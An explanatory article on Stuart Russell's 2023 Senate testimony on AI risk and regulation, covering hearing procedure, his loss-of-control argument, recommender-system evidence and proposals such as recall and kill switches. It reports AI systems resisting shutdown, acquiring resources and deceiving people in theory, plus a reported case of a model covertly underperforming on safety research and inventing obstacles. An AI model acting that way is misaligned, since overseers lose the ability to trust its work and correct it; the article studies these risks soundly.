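# Stuart Russell's July 2023 Senate testimony on AI

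## The hearing and its witnesses

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, testified to a United States Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and the rules Congress should make for it. The other two witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. All three testified under oath.

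The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. Blumenthal opened the session at 3:07 p.m. and closed it at 5:22, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended.

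### How a Senate hearing works

Witnesses need an invitation to testify at a Senate hearing. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter. Committees generally want a range of opinion, but no rule requires one, and a committee may choose to hear only people who take a particular view. Senators from the minority party can insist on their own witnesses for at least one day of hearings, but they seldom use this right, and the two parties typically settle the list informally.

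According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* guide on witness testimony (2026), witnesses normally submit a written statement of any length at least a day before the hearing, then summarise it briefly aloud. Russell spoke for a few minutes. Most of the reasoning behind his proposals appears only in his written statement, which fills about twenty pages of the official record and has 44 footnotes. His research centre at Berkeley also published the statement, as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023).

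The senators then questioned the witnesses in rounds of seven minutes each. Blumenthal spent most of his first round asking each witness about threats to the 2024 election. Staff often draft the questions, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and senators use them to clarify a witness's claims, build a public record and gather information for later action. The format is poor for testing a technical argument, because three experts can use up seven minutes before anyone has had to defend anything. Senators may also send written questions afterwards, so Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks.

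The Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses, which most Senate committees rarely do at hearings on possible legislation. The oath gives witnesses good reason not to lie about facts, but it can't do much to make forecasts more reliable, and much of that afternoon's testimony consisted of forecasts.

A subcommittee hearing does not itself make law. A subcommittee answers to its parent committee, which can only recommend bills to the full Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025). The House of Representatives must then pass the same text, and the president ordinarily has to sign it. No rule requires senators to draft a bill from what they have heard at a hearing, or to vote on one, according to the service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026). Blumenthal said that he wanted the session to lead to "real laws, enforceable laws".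 Hawley sounded less sure, saying that in his time in the Senate he had heard a lot of talk about regulating the big technology companies but had seen "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote on meaningful legislation.

### From ChatGPT to the hearing

The subject was new to most senators, who had taken it up because of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Russell explained the idea to the subcommittee, starting with the basics. Any language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is, so after "happy" it ranks "birthday" far above "under". A very simple model counts pairs of words and generates text that hardly looks like English. A model that uses the three preceding words writes fairly grammatical sentences that wander off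 the subject. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described uses about 3,000 preceding words. It is a circuit with 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, which OpenAI tuned on several hundred billion words of text.

Prediction alone does not make a helpful chatbot, so OpenAI added two more stages of training. In the first, paid participants held thousands of conversations in pairs, with one person asking questions and the other playing a polite machine, and the model learned from the transcripts to answer questions. In the second, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, thousands of people ranked the model's possible answers for accuracy, politeness and similar qualities, and the system adjusted itself towards the answers they preferred. Russell wrote that this second stage makes racist remarks and dangerous advice less frequent but does not eliminate them.

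Russell worried most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension. He said that building it had been his field's stated goal from its earliest days, and he thought language models were one part of what AGI would require but not yet AGI themselves. His definition does not require consciousness. A chess program beats a human player because it is better at chess, whether or not it feels anything, and Russell thought films about machines waking up had misled people on this point.

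The subcommittee held its first AI hearing on 16 May 2023. Blumenthal began by playing what sounded like his own voice reading an opening statement (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Software had cloned the voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Hawley said they could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet burst into public view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government might require licences and safety tests for AI models above a capability threshold. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted narrower rules that covered particular risky uses of AI, not the technology itself.

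Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Many leading researchers and company heads signed it. Russell noted in his written testimony that all three of the July witnesses had signed it too.

Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill called the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Witnesses had told the subcommittee that AI companies should not have the same protection, and the bill would have denied it to them. Hawley argued that a right means nothing to people who cannot go to court to enforce it.

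On 21 July, four days before the hearing, the White House announced that seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had made eight voluntary commitments on matters such as security testing and transparency. Blumenthal praised the announcement but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". Russell made a similar complaint, writing that the companies had promised only to "give significant attention" to several kinds of dangerous behaviour by AI systems.

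The hearing was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to *The Future is Here* (2023) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### The three witnesses

Russell wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook, with Peter Norvig. Its fourth edition came out in 2020. He earned a physics degree at Oxford and finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, then joined the faculty at Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In the decade before the hearing, most of his research was on what he calls the problem of control, which is how people can keep power forever over machines that become more powerful than they are.

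He was also no newcomer to advising governments. Russell listed five international processes in which he had a part:

- At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, he co-chaired an expert group on the future of AI.
- At the World Economic Forum, the body behind the annual meetings in Davos, he co-chaired a council that was working on the regulation of generative AI.
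- For UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, he sat on a group that helps member states turn its agreed principles on AI ethics into law.
- In the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum, he represented the United States in the working group on responsible AI.
- For the European Union he had given extensive analysis to the team that first drafted the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and had since advised members of the European Parliament.

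The influence of Russell's testimony is hard to trace because a government that later adopted one of his recommendations may well have heard it from him elsewhere. The EU had been hearing from him for years, and Blumenthal introduced him as a scholar whose work had shaped the European law.

Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for helping to develop deep learning, the method of training large neural networks used to build today's language models. He founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. He told the senators that because of systems like ChatGPT, he had shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or even centuries to between a few years and a few decades.

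Amodei had worked at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic, which had launched the second version of its language model, Claude, that month. He was the only one of the three witnesses who led an AI company, so the tests and audits he asked Congress to require would have applied to his own products as well as his competitors'.

### What Blumenthal already wanted

Before the witnesses spoke, Blumenthal announced that he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency". The agency he described would set and enforce rules, and fund research on countermeasures against AI systems that escape human control. He also listed standards on which he thought the two parties were converging. Companies doing high-risk AI development would need a licence. Independent third parties, or preferably the new agency, would test and audit their systems. The law would restrict some uses of AI in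 elections and nuclear warfare. Companies would have to label or watermark AI-generated material, disclose when they were using AI, and give researchers access to data.

Blumenthal, the chair, had therefore already accepted much of Russell's advice. In his spoken statement, Russell said the committee had discussed outside testing, licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body, "all of which I support", and then moved on to measures of his own. An agency or a licensing scheme in a later proposal by Blumenthal is thus weak evidence that Russell persuaded him. At most, the testimony gave Blumenthal more reasons for measures he already favored and a distinguished name to cite.

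Blumenthal told the witnesses that he had already read their written statements, so he could have taken parts of his list from them. The May hearing makes that unlikely for most of the list. His opening remarks of 16 May, in the record by Hendrix, include testing, disclosure of risks, access for researchers, limits on use and legal liability, and Altman suggested licensing to him the same day. Russell proposed a mandatory kill switch and the forced recall of AI systems that break the rules, which appear in neither of Blumenthal's two opening statements. Those proposals are better places to look for Russell's influence on what senators did next.

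### Broker or advocate

In his well-known book *The Honest Broker*, the science policy scholar Roger Pielke considered what kind of help a legislator should expect from a scientist. In its closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) argued that scientists can choose whether and how they take part in politics, and that the choice has consequences for both science and policy. He distinguished four roles, two of which hardly fit a Senate witness with a list of proposals: the "pure scientist", who would rather not engage at all, and the "science arbiter", who answers a decision-maker's factual questions.

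The other two matter more here. In *SERIES*, a later online introduction to the scheme, Pielke defines an "issue advocate" as someone who tries to narrow decision-makers' choices, often to a single one. An "honest broker" tries to clarify or add to those choices and leaves the decision to others. Pielke compares the broker to a travel website such as Expedia, which shows people their options without recommending any.

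By these definitions Russell was an issue advocate, because most of his advice told Congress what to do. He occasionally laid out options without choosing one, as when he noted that supporters of an international body disagreed about which existing agency to copy. Pielke grants advocates "a noble role in any democracy" and reserves his criticism for stealth advocacy, in which scientists present a political preference as a finding. Russell marked his opinions as opinions. A milder version of the problem remains, since his technical account of AI and his recommendations came in one document from one expert, and a senator without training in the subject could not easily tell where the textbook material ended and the case for regulation began.

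It may also be too much to ask one witness to be a broker. Pielke thinks a single person can rarely do it, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant to a policy, so he would leave the job to well-constituted committees. Some scholars doubt the division itself. The essay *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by 4S, a society for the social study of science, takes the idea of the "thoughtful partisan" from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Such a partisan openly serves some interests and values over others but works towards solving a shared problem and does not try to shrink the public's choices. Russell could plausibly be called one too, at least where he asked for more research and more expertise inside government.

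Pielke accepts that a legislature can manage without brokers when the advocates together cover the range of options. The May panel came closer to that than the July panel because Altman and Montgomery disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI models themselves or only their uses. All three July witnesses had signed the same statement on extinction, and all three asked in their opening remarks for binding rules on the companies that build the most powerful systems.

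## How Russell explained loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. Russell argued that this could happen even if the machine had no malice or consciousness and nobody intended it, because of how his field defines intelligence.

Russell wrote in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that early AI researchers borrowed the notion of rationality from philosophy and economics, and called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions were likely to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives. For example, programmers define checkmate and write software that pursues it, and a driver gives a navigation app a destination and lets it find the route. Russell called this the "standard model" and noted that control theory, statistics and economics also rely on it.

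### The King Midas problem

The trouble starts when people state an objective wrongly. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek myth who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then saw his food, drink and family turn to gold too. Midas stated his wish clearly, but he left out nearly everything else he cared about. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, applied the image to a badly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI system.

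A wrong objective does limited harm in a weak system, because people can notice the mistake and switch the machine off. Russell wrote that more intelligent systems could act to pre-empt such interference, acquire more resources and, if necessary, deceive people about their intentions. He left the argument for this to the literature, referring the senators to works including his own book *Human Compatible* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A machine will not achieve its objective, whatever it is, if someone switches it off, so a machine that can work this out has a reason to stop people from doing so. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, which help with almost any objective. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, was still making this argument in September 2026, the month he addressed a briefing for senators. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could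 end*, Ma (2026) reported Hinton's warning that an AI system might derive subgoals that led it to want to get rid of people, even with no bad actor involved.

The machine would not need a robot body. Russell pointed out that software could already send email, post on social media, hire people to carry out any task, and buy goods and services online, including DNA synthesis.

The argument depends mostly on the step from a wrong objective to resistance. A chess program pursues checkmate but does not resist being shut down, because its calculations cover only the board. The argument therefore applies only to systems that can model the wider world, including their own operators, and act in it. Russell made much the same distinction in an October 2026 interview, the subject of The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ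 з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he said that the standard model had worked well for a robot that could only move around a laboratory, since people could foresee most of what it might do, but that it breaks down once a system has far more options and acts in the real world.

OpenAI had just scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive, and Russell said in that interview that "it's about time". InternetUA reported that he also regretted the term alignment, which he said he had first used in 2014. People had taken it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. This is the Midas argument again, that if nobody can write down everything people care about, no fixed objective will ever match it. Although the interview's headline sounds like a retreat from the research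 programme he had described to the Senate, his view does not have to contradict his 2023 prediction that researchers would eventually build provably safe AI, since a machine might be safe without knowing exactly what people want.

### Goals learned by imitation

Russell made a separate argument about large language models, which he considered a worse case. The Midas argument does not obviously cover them, because nobody gives ChatGPT an objective like checkmate.

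Training a model on human text is a form of imitation learning, in which one system learns to copy another's behaviour. People usually choose their words for some larger purpose, such as selling a product, winning office or persuading someone to marry them, so a model that copies those choices may also pick up the purposes. Russell compared these purposes to languages. A model trained on a mix of languages learns a separate mode for each, and it might likewise learn one mode for selling and another for courting. Something in the conversation then triggers a mode, and the model chooses its words to achieve the corresponding goal. These goals can conflict, so the same model might try to convince one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Nobody understands how LLMs work inside, so nobody can list the goals a given model has acquired.

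Russell's example was "Sydney", a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its search engine, Bing. In February 2023, Sydney told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose for pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but Sydney kept returning to love. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

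The transcript is consistent with Russell's account but doesn't establish it. A model that merely continued a conversation in the style of lovesick people would also have kept returning to love, because they write repetitively. A system that changed tactics when one approach failed would be better evidence. Russell also reported that ChatGPT had said an elephant is bigger than a cat and then that neither is bigger than the other, and he took such contradictions as evidence that it might not consult any coherent model of the world. That is somewhat at odds with his argument, since a system without such a model would not be very good at pursuing goals. Still, Russell had claimed only that LLMs "may be forming their own objectives".

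Three years later, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and its researchers did not find the exact cause.

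This is good evidence for Russell's claim that developers cannot tell what a model is trying to do, but weaker evidence that imitation is the source of the problem. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which does not train a model to copy people. It was also associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, which OpenAI thought the model would often have been right to refuse openly. However, such doubts are as human as anything on Russell's list.

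Anthropic, Amodei's company, claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason will stop applying as the models improve. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

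### Russell's forecasts

The urgency of the problem in 2023 depended on how near AGI was, and Russell hedged a good deal about that. He considered LLMs only one part of AGI and listed their limitations. They had no memory beyond the text in front of them. They passed every input through a fixed number of circuit layers, so they could not use more computation on a harder problem and had difficulty with complex plans. They still got multi-digit addition wrong after training on millions of examples.

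Russell thought that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI. In his view, researchers still had to find a design that lets a system keep a consistent internal model of the world, learn cumulatively, and plan over long periods. He used LIGO as a benchmark, an observatory that drew on centuries of physics to detect gravitational waves from over a billion light years away. He wrote that nobody had even the beginning of an idea of how an LLM could do something similar.

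Parts of Russell's explanation have dated badly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled human, before a model fails at it more than half the time. On largely software tasks, that length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026, and tasks that long require planning.

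The remark about addition looks even more dated. In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof, which is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check step by step. The proof is a fair answer to the LIGO challenge but not a complete one, because nobody had to build an instrument and Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

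His forecast about scale is harder to judge, because developers scaled up their models and also trained them with reinforcement learning, gave them tools and had them reason at length in writing before answering. Russell had warned against complacency because many research groups were looking for ways around the weaknesses he listed.

Russell would not put a date on the missing breakthroughs, and he explained why with a story. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction. The story proves only that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, and experts have also promised many technologies that came late or never. Russell's advice rests instead on his preference for preparing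 now and having time to spare over preparing too late. That will persuade people who think preparing early has few drawbacks. Like Rutherford's remark, Russell's own list of what LLMs could not do proved wrong, in little more than three years.

Russell also expected money to keep driving AI development. He wrote that AGI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, a tenfold increase in world output with a present value of about $14 quadrillion. If world output is roughly $100 trillion a year, a tenfold rise adds $900 trillion annually, and a permanent stream of that size is worth $14 quadrillion today at a discount rate of a little over 6%. Russell did not state his rate, and at 5% the total would be $18 quadrillion, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale. He compared the prize to a magnet that pulls harder as the field gets closer. By February 2026 he was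 describing company heads as trapped by it. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, quoted him as saying that each of the main chief executives wants to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because investors would throw out anyone who tried.

### What he said aloud

Russell told the senators that Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, had warned in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He compared humanity's response to receiving an email from an alien civilisation announcing its arrival and replying, "Humanity is currently out of the office." He added that humanity was now back in the office and had read the email.

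In his spoken remarks, Russell left out the Sydney chatbot, the steps of the imitation argument, the weaknesses of LLMs and the Rutherford story, which Blumenthal had read and quoted back to him. He also cut the passage about AI systems pre-empting interference, gaining resources and deceiving people. That cut weakened his explanation, because the audience heard that machines might take control and how objectives go wrong, but not how the second could lead to the first.

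Several of the claims that survived came out stronger, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's record shows.

| Subject | Written statement | Spoken statement |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's warning | It "seems probable" that machines would soon outstrip people | What to expect "once AI outstrips our feeble powers" |
| Value of AGI | "about 14 quadrillion dollars" | "at least $14 quadrillion" |
| Goals in LLMs | They "may absorb all-too-human goals" | They "probably absorb all-too-human goals" |
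| Social media | Theory and simulations "suggest" manipulation | Algorithms learned to get clicks "by manipulating human users and polarizing societies" |

Most of these changes are small, and people drop qualifiers when they speak. Russell did say "in my view" before stating that LLMs are not AGI, but the phrase is missing from *AI Regulation*, the text of the speech from his own Center for Human-Compatible AI. The social media claim matters most because it was his only real-world example of the Midas problem.

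### The social media example

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos a person sees, and platforms train it to maximise clicks or other engagement. In his written statement, Russell first treated the harm from such systems as a hypothesis. He cited a 2022 paper he had written with Micah Carroll and two other colleagues, in which theory and simulations suggested that such a system learns to change its users over time so that their next choices become easier to predict. He supported the claim about polarisation only with what he called common sense, reasoning that people with extreme views are more predictable, so one would expect the system to produce more of them. A few pages later, in the passage on King Midas, he wrote without qualification that recommender systems "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies".

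Russell had tried to get better evidence. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, that a large platform had negotiated a research agreement for three years and then pulled out. An OECD official told him he was about the tenth person with that story. Russell was again more careful in this answer, saying that the systems "can" shift public opinion and that citizens have a right to know "if" an algorithm is subverting their democracy.

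Russell had also written that the platforms' secrecy ruled out large-scale experiments. In the month he testified, researchers published several that they had run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a simple newest-first feed, and another changed how much people saw from like-minded sources. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reported that the experiments found no evidence of an effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Those results count against Russell's claim, but they hardly disprove his complaint about access, because the researchers needed Meta's cooperation to get them.

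In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the platform's permission. They recruited American users, who installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model flagged political posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving such posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others. The 1,256 people who finished the study rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each change to at least three years of the trend in American partisan hostility, but the confidence intervals extend almost to zero.

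So the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. But the reordering did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, and hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. These results do not fit well with the idea that an algorithm polarises people because polarisation increases engagement, though a week is short for a process Russell described as long-term.

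*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. It had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved to the right on current issues. The paper reports that they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. An experiment like Meta's, which only turns an algorithm off, could therefore miss effects the algorithm had already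 had.

These results support Russell on influence more than on polarisation. Opinions on X moved in one direction, whereas he had expected a politically neutral algorithm to make people more extreme. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, also reports no effect on which party people said they supported. None of the experiments tested whether the software had learned to make its users more predictable, which is what Russell meant by manipulation. The results would support a weaker claim than his: on at least one platform, a ranking algorithm can shift some political opinions by about five percentage points.

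## The rules Russell asked Congress to make

In his written statement, Russell admitted that nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that prohibits exactly the AI systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems that could lead to them, so he could not tell Congress which systems to ban. He also could not offer an approved design for companies to copy, as exists for nuclear power stations. He thought the existing methods for making a language model safer after its initial training were so porous that, if they were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

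Russell therefore settled for rules against particular kinds of behaviour, which he called "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. A system would be unfit for sale if it broke any of them, and might still be dangerous even if it followed them all.

Under these rules the provider would have to show that its system met the criteria, and the government would not have to prove that the system was dangerous. Russell said the same principle already applies to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. Food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches face far more regulations than AI. He wrote "so be it" about cases where a provider could not show that its system was safe.

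### Licences and a new agency

Russell wanted the government to license providers and keep a register of hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. He considered this a prerequisite for the other rules, presumably because a regulator can't act against a system it doesn't know about. He argued that the requirements need not be onerous, because an American restaurant must get about ten permits and train every employee, and some 50,000 new restaurants still open each year.

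The restaurant comparison addresses the complaint about paperwork, but restaurant owners know how to pass a hygiene inspection, while nobody knew how to show that an LLM was safe. It also does little to address the objection from computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that licensing would entrench large firms. Hawley told the July hearing that his own nightmare was AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations. Krasodomski (2026) raised a similar worry in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urging readers to take Anthropic's latest warning seriously but not to accept it as a pretext for entrenching American AI companies.

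Russell did not address this objection at the hearing, though he seems to have seen some merit in it. Elsewhere in his statement he described licensing authorities as "cumbersome and potentially restrictive" and preferred a technical check that would make them unnecessary. A licence required only above a capability threshold, as Altman had suggested in May, would spare most small firms but still hinder a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

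Russell wanted a new federal agency to issue rules as well as enforce them, mainly because it could act faster than Congress. The EU had drafted its AI Act without LLMs in mind and had to add a whole section on them. He expected any statute Congress passed to become outdated in the same way unless an agency could update the rules. An agency would also bring expertise into government and give the United States a single representative in international talks. Russell told Hawley that AI would probably end up producing most of the country's economic output, so the country would eventually need a regulator.

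Blumenthal, who wanted an agency himself, warned that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He proposed letting people sue AI companies directly, and all three witnesses nodded. Russell had already complained that the government does not enforce the rules it has. He guessed that companies commit hundreds of billions of federal crimes a year, possibly a trillion, by making automated calls to people on the Do Not Call list. A trillion is hard to believe, since it would mean about eight calls a day for every American. But his complaint about enforcement applies to his own proposals too. A new agency would have to hire people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate.

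Russell also thought an international coordinating body was essential. He argued that every state wants AI systems to stay under human control, so agreement should be possible, as it was on nuclear safety and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He suggested that a research organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could work alongside the coordinating body.

### The right to know, and the ban on killing

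The first of Russell's two rules on what people may use AI for is an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. He told Blumenthal that labels may not be enough to protect this right, because a short piece of text may give no clue to its origin if its author wants to hide it. He recommended a proposal from the Global Partnership on AI that companies keep an encrypted store of everything their models produce. A social media platform could then check a suspicious post against the store without seeing anyone's private conversations.

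The second is a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill human beings. Military weapons fall under other committees, so Russell gave a civilian example, a front-door security camera armed to deter intruders. He wrote that the simplest restriction would be that no computer may control a device designed to cause physical harm. Taken literally, that would also cover a guided missile. He saw a better chance of quick agreement on keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, since both the United States and China had said it should have no part in them.

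### Unacceptable behaviours and recall

People now usually refer to the core of Russell's proposal as "red lines", but the phrase does not occur in his July statement or in the transcript of the hearing. He wrote of "unacceptable behaviors" and named several:

- copying itself
- breaking into other computer systems
- giving guidance on biological or chemical weapons
- defaming real people

He suggested that another rule might stop systems from revealing secret or proprietary information in their training data.

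The list mixes possible steps towards a loss of control, such as self-replication, with more ordinary harms, such as defamation. Russell included defamation because a company would have to understand and control its model far better than any company did in 2023 to guarantee that it would never defame anyone. He expected the rules to force companies to do the research this required, which would also help with dangers that nobody could yet define.

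Russell testified that a system that broke a rule should be recalled and kept off the market until the company could demonstrate that it would never do the same thing again. He told Blumenthal that, by the figures he had seen, about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. No government agency could match that with safety grants. But a recall might bankrupt a company, he said, so investors would want some of their money spent on understanding the system or, if that proved impossible, on redesigning it. He made the same point about red lines at a technology festival in September 2023, saying that "it puts the existential risk on the company" (Fortune, 2023).

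The incentive works only if someone notices the violation. A company that stands to lose everything over a violation also has a strong reason to keep quiet about it, and in 2023 AI companies had no duty to report such incidents. Blumenthal suggested a reporting requirement modelled on the one in aviation, and Russell agreed that reporting had to come before recall.

Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, remembered consumers ignoring recalls. That is a smaller problem for a chatbot than for a car, because the company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it from everyone at once. Blumenthal also wanted "a cop on the AI beat" with real enforcement powers, which the recall would need.

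### Would recall ban every language model?

In his opening remarks, Russell anticipated the developers' likely objection that LLMs have no notion of truth and that nobody can stop them from misbehaving occasionally.

If a chatbot gives one billion answers a day, or 365 billion a year, and each answer has the same small, independent chance *p* of breaking a rule, the chance of a year without a violation is (1 − *p*) to the power of 365 billion, or about *e* to the power of (−365 billion × *p*). For that chance to reach 95%, 365 billion × *p* must be about 0.051, so *p* must be about 1.4 in 10 trillion. A chatbot that failed once in a billion answers would break a rule about once a day.

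Only some answers give the model a chance to break a rule, but that helps less than one might expect. If one answer in a thousand concerned a real person, the model could defame someone in only 1.4 of every 10 billion answers about real people.

No company could confirm such a rate by testing. To be 95% confident that the overall failure rate was no higher than 1.4 in 10 trillion, a company would need about 21 trillion test answers without a single failure, as many answers as the chatbot gives in 58 years. The result would also hold only if users behaved like the testers, and some users work hard to make a model misbehave.

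The objection is right about the effect of the rule, and Russell's own evidence supports it. His statement described ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment case against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. It also cited an MIT experiment in which chatbots gave students detailed help towards obtaining pandemic pathogens. He wrote that systems which do either "cannot be allowed to remain in the market", so, read strictly, he was asking Congress to take ChatGPT off sale.

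Russell did not dispute that compliance might be impossible with the technology developers had chosen, but his reply was "This is no excuse." He thought that was their problem, as it would be for an aircraft maker whose planes could not pass inspection. His position is consistent, but it means giving up a product that was already useful to millions of people, even over harms like defamation, which courts can often remedy with damages. A legislator could reasonably accept his argument for a rule against self-replication but reject it for a rule against defamation.

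He later allowed for some of this. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he said in a January 2026 webinar that different harms call for different tolerances, and that a system impersonating a human might be acceptable once a month. At a billion answers a day, that permits about one failure in 30 billion answers, more than 200 times the rate in the example above. Even so, a rate that low would be very hard to verify by testing.

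Russell compared the AI industry to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating people or dropping them in the ocean, and the companies say they can't offer any guarantees because they don't know how birds work. He suggested that training a giant black box might not be a feasible way to build systems that have to meet such guarantees.

### Kill switches and released models

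Russell's termination obligation would require each provider to build in a way to shut down a system and all its copies, show that it works, and use it under certain conditions, such as self-replication. He took the idea from guidelines the Center for AI and Digital Policy published in 2018, and Blumenthal mentioned that Microsoft had a similar idea, which it called "safety brakes". A kill switch in a later bill therefore might not have come from Russell.

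Amodei supported both the switch and recall. He said tests should ideally catch dangerous models before release, but the science of testing was so immature that some would probably pass.

Neither remedy works well once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then run a copy. Amodei explained that after releasing a model, a company can no longer monitor its use, alter it or cut off a user. Bengio wanted governments to prevent further releases of the largest models. Russell suggested holding the companies that release models liable. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, he said, a warning on the packet would not excuse the seller.

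By December, Russell was proposing a more ambitious answer. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum on AI risk, he proposed that every copy of an open model should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he also points out how easily people can remove the safety training from open models. Someone who can do that can probably remove the shutdown code too.

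Russell's July statement contains a better answer, but one that is much harder to carry out. He conceded that policing the spread of software seems essentially impossible, and proposed controlling the hardware instead. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and their factories cost tens of billions of dollars. Computers now run almost any program unless something marks it as malicious. Russell wanted computers that run a program only after establishing that it is safe.

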